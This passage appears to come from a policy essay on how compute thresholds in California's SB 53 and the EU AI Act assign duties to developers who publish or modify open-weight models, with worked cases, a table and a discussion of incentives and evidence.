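The defunct AI Diffusion rule did not control published weights, however much compute the developer had used. A company that trained an open model further, beyond the rule's limits, would have needed a licence to export the new weights unless it published them. In the EU, by contrast, publishing a model can create duties.

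California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has no exemption for open release. It mentions open source only once, when it lists the open-source community among the groups whose views the state's Department of Technology must consider in its annual review of the law's definitions. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the statute defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights.

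Some of SB 53's other duties don't fit open models well. Large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, but not released ones. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, but it is hard to see what access would be unauthorised once anyone can download them. The developer must still report other critical incidents, but it can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers, so it might first learn of an incident from the news.

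The duties are light for small developers. If a developer has revenue of up to $500 million, its transparency report has to include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. An ordinary model card can cover all of these. The civil penalties apply only to developers with higher revenue.

Suppose an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and courts decide that upstream compute counts under California's law. A hobbyist who fine-tuned the model and published the result would have to complete a model card and report critical incidents, but would face no civil penalty for failing to do so. A supermarket chain with revenue of $600 million that made the same small change would be a large frontier developer. It would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the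 state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, and it could face the penalties. A full count would therefore be hardest on large companies outside the AI industry, which are unlikely to have staff who could write such a framework.

The Department of Technology's review, with first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, is a chance to settle whether upstream compute counts. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the department must consider whether developers can tell if the law covers them, how complex the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The California Legislature also wants developers to be able to find out before training starts, if possible. These considerations favour counting only a developer's own compute, because the developer can plan it and a cloud company can check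 it, while the upstream figure may be only an estimate.

### Who has the duties when the base model is open

When a developer modifies someone else's open model, the duties can fall on the original developer, the modifier, both or neither. The table shows who would have the EU's systemic-risk duties in four cases. The columns for the exclusion and the full count assume that the EU has no separate limit for modifications.

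| Case | Open-resource exclusion | Full count | Current EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 4 × 10^25 FLOP; modifier adds 10^20 | Original developer | Both | Original developer |
| Base of 4 × 10^25 FLOP; modifier adds 2 × 10^25 | Both | Both | Both |
| Base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP; modifier adds 4 × 10^24 | Neither | Modifier | Modifier |
| Base of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, whose developer has ruled out the EU; a company sells a product there that contains the unmodified model | Possibly nobody | The company | The company |

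If someone who makes a small modification to a model has no duties, the original provider's assessment has to cover what such modifiers are likely to do. The Commission thinks the original provider can't foresee the effects of large modifications. This implies that the Commission expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

The original developer may be able to do little about these effects after release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. The provider of an open model can delete its own upload, but it can't retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded. Removing copies from other websites would mean dealing with the people who uploaded them, because the Commission doesn't treat a website that hosts someone else's model as the model's provider.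 Any precaution that depends on controlling the weights therefore has to be taken before release.

**Original developers outside the EU.** The AI Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world that places a model on the EU market, but enforcement is harder when the developer has no staff or assets there. An authorised representative would give the Commission a contact in the EU, but the open-release exemption removes the duty to appoint one. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the AI Office's first requests show it expects providers to have checked which category their model is in, prepared documentation and appointed a representative. But a foreign laboratory that openly releases a model below the systemic-risk category can lawfully have neither documentation nor a representative.

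The original developer and the modifier can also have different deadlines. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Alibaba placed Qwen3-235B-A22B on the EU market when it first released the model in April 2025, it can use this transition period. A much smaller company that trained the model further in 2026, using more than a third of the original compute, would have to comply immediately because it would be the provider of a new model.

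If a model's developer has clearly ruled out its use in the EU, a company that sells a product containing the model there becomes the model's provider. This company probably can't use the open-release exemption, because a licence that excludes the EU doesn't allow free use. It would therefore have to document a model it knows only from the outside. The Commission lets companies that modify a model document only their own changes, but that doesn't help this company because it hasn't made any.

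An open-resource exclusion might leave nobody with systemic-risk duties in this case. The company used no training compute of its own, so its total would be zero, although the model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is another reason for the exclusion to apply only when the licence permits what the developer does with the model. Under that condition, the company would have to count the full 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because its use breaches the licence.

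### What developers might do in response

The exclusion would make open models more attractive to build on. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a developer that pays for access to a closed company's weights, or gets them through a partnership, has to count the compute used to produce them, while one that downloads an open model doesn't. A laboratory that publishes a base model could also benefit, but only if other developers publish their improvements to it. The laboratory could then build on an improved version without counting the compute they added.

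Full counting would make small modifications riskier, and in the EU it might discourage publishing them more than making them. A provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market. A company that trains an open model further and uses it only internally usually doesn't have these duties, unless the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. If publication brought the full systemic-risk duties, a small laboratory could still do the training without publishing the result.

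Hobbyists may be less exposed to these duties. The AI Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supply is free. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby could argue that this isn't commercial activity. The guidelines don't settle the point, though they list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

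If everyone who fine-tuned a model above 10^25 FLOP had systemic-risk duties, publishers of base models might also stay just below that amount so that people would keep using their models. The leading open-weight models with public estimates are all below 10^25 FLOP, but this isn't evidence of such planning. Their developers may have had too few chips to train larger models, and they have their own reasons to avoid the systemic-risk category.

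### The evidence so far

Most of these effects are predictions with little direct evidence behind them. The European Commission claims that its approach "ensures that the vast majority of developers can innovate" without excessive burden. The claim was plausible, because few modifications were large enough to exceed the one-third limit. But the Commission published it shortly before the duties began to apply, so it had not yet seen how developers would respond.

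The European Commission held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, inviting comments from model providers, companies that build on their models, researchers and civil society. Afterwards it changed the proposed threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP. It explained that several of its original examples below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it didn't consider representative of the models the Act should cover. This shows that the Commission wanted to leave small research projects out, but not that any laboratory had stopped releasing models because of the rules.

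Developers' public positions are also hard to interpret. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta, which had published some of the most widely used open-weight models, refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The refusal is weak evidence on whether counting upstream compute discourages anyone from publishing or reusing a model, because the Code also covers closed models and companies that don't sign have the same legal duties as those that do. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information.

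A full count could affect many people, because Hugging Face hosts many modified models, such as the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B. But nearly all of these modifications are probably far too small to make anyone a provider under the one-third rule, so their number isn't evidence of how people would respond to having duties.

Cursor's Composer 2 is a more informative case. Cursor reportedly built it on Kimi K2.5 after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so the EU's decision to count the base model's compute did not stop Cursor from building on an existing model. This is only weak evidence against a deterrent effect, because Cursor's own compute was probably above the threshold anyway.

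A better test would compare modified models released before and after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If full counting discourages reuse, developers are likely to avoid base models that would take their total just above 10^25 more often after that date, and to keep more of their larger modifications private. Researchers would need compute figures for both the base models and the modifications, and publishers often don't provide them.

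### The case for stricter coverage and the case for openness

The case for covering open models strictly is that nobody can recall them after release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict access or retrain it, but people with copies of a dangerous open model will keep using them, and some will remove the safeguards. On this view, anyone who publishes a more capable version should assess it first, whether they did all of the training or only the last part.

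The best reply is that an assessment is useful only if the new version adds something. When the base model is already public, reports on minor variants would give the Commission more work without making anyone safer, and people who want to cause harm wouldn't file a report at all. This argument is convincing for small modifications but much weaker for the developer that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 8 × 10^24, because the base developer never had to assess systemic risk and the modified model may have capabilities that no public model had before.

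Supporters of open models can argue that full counting would push small developers towards closed models. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's API may not count as its modifier, because the provider keeps control of the weights. If even small modifications to an open model brought systemic-risk duties, a start-up could avoid them by paying a large AI company to fine-tune a closed model through its API. The public would then have fewer models to inspect and adapt, and the start-up would depend on a supplier that could raise its prices or withdraw the model.

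This is a strong argument against a full count for every modification, but exempting modifications below a minimum amount of added compute would largely answer it. Under the EU's one-third rule, the start-up can already fine-tune an open model without becoming a provider. The European Commission describes this as a pragmatic approach under which only those who make significant modifications have a provider's duties. Unlike the start-up, a company that can pay for 4 × 10^24 FLOP of further training can probably afford to test the result before publishing it.
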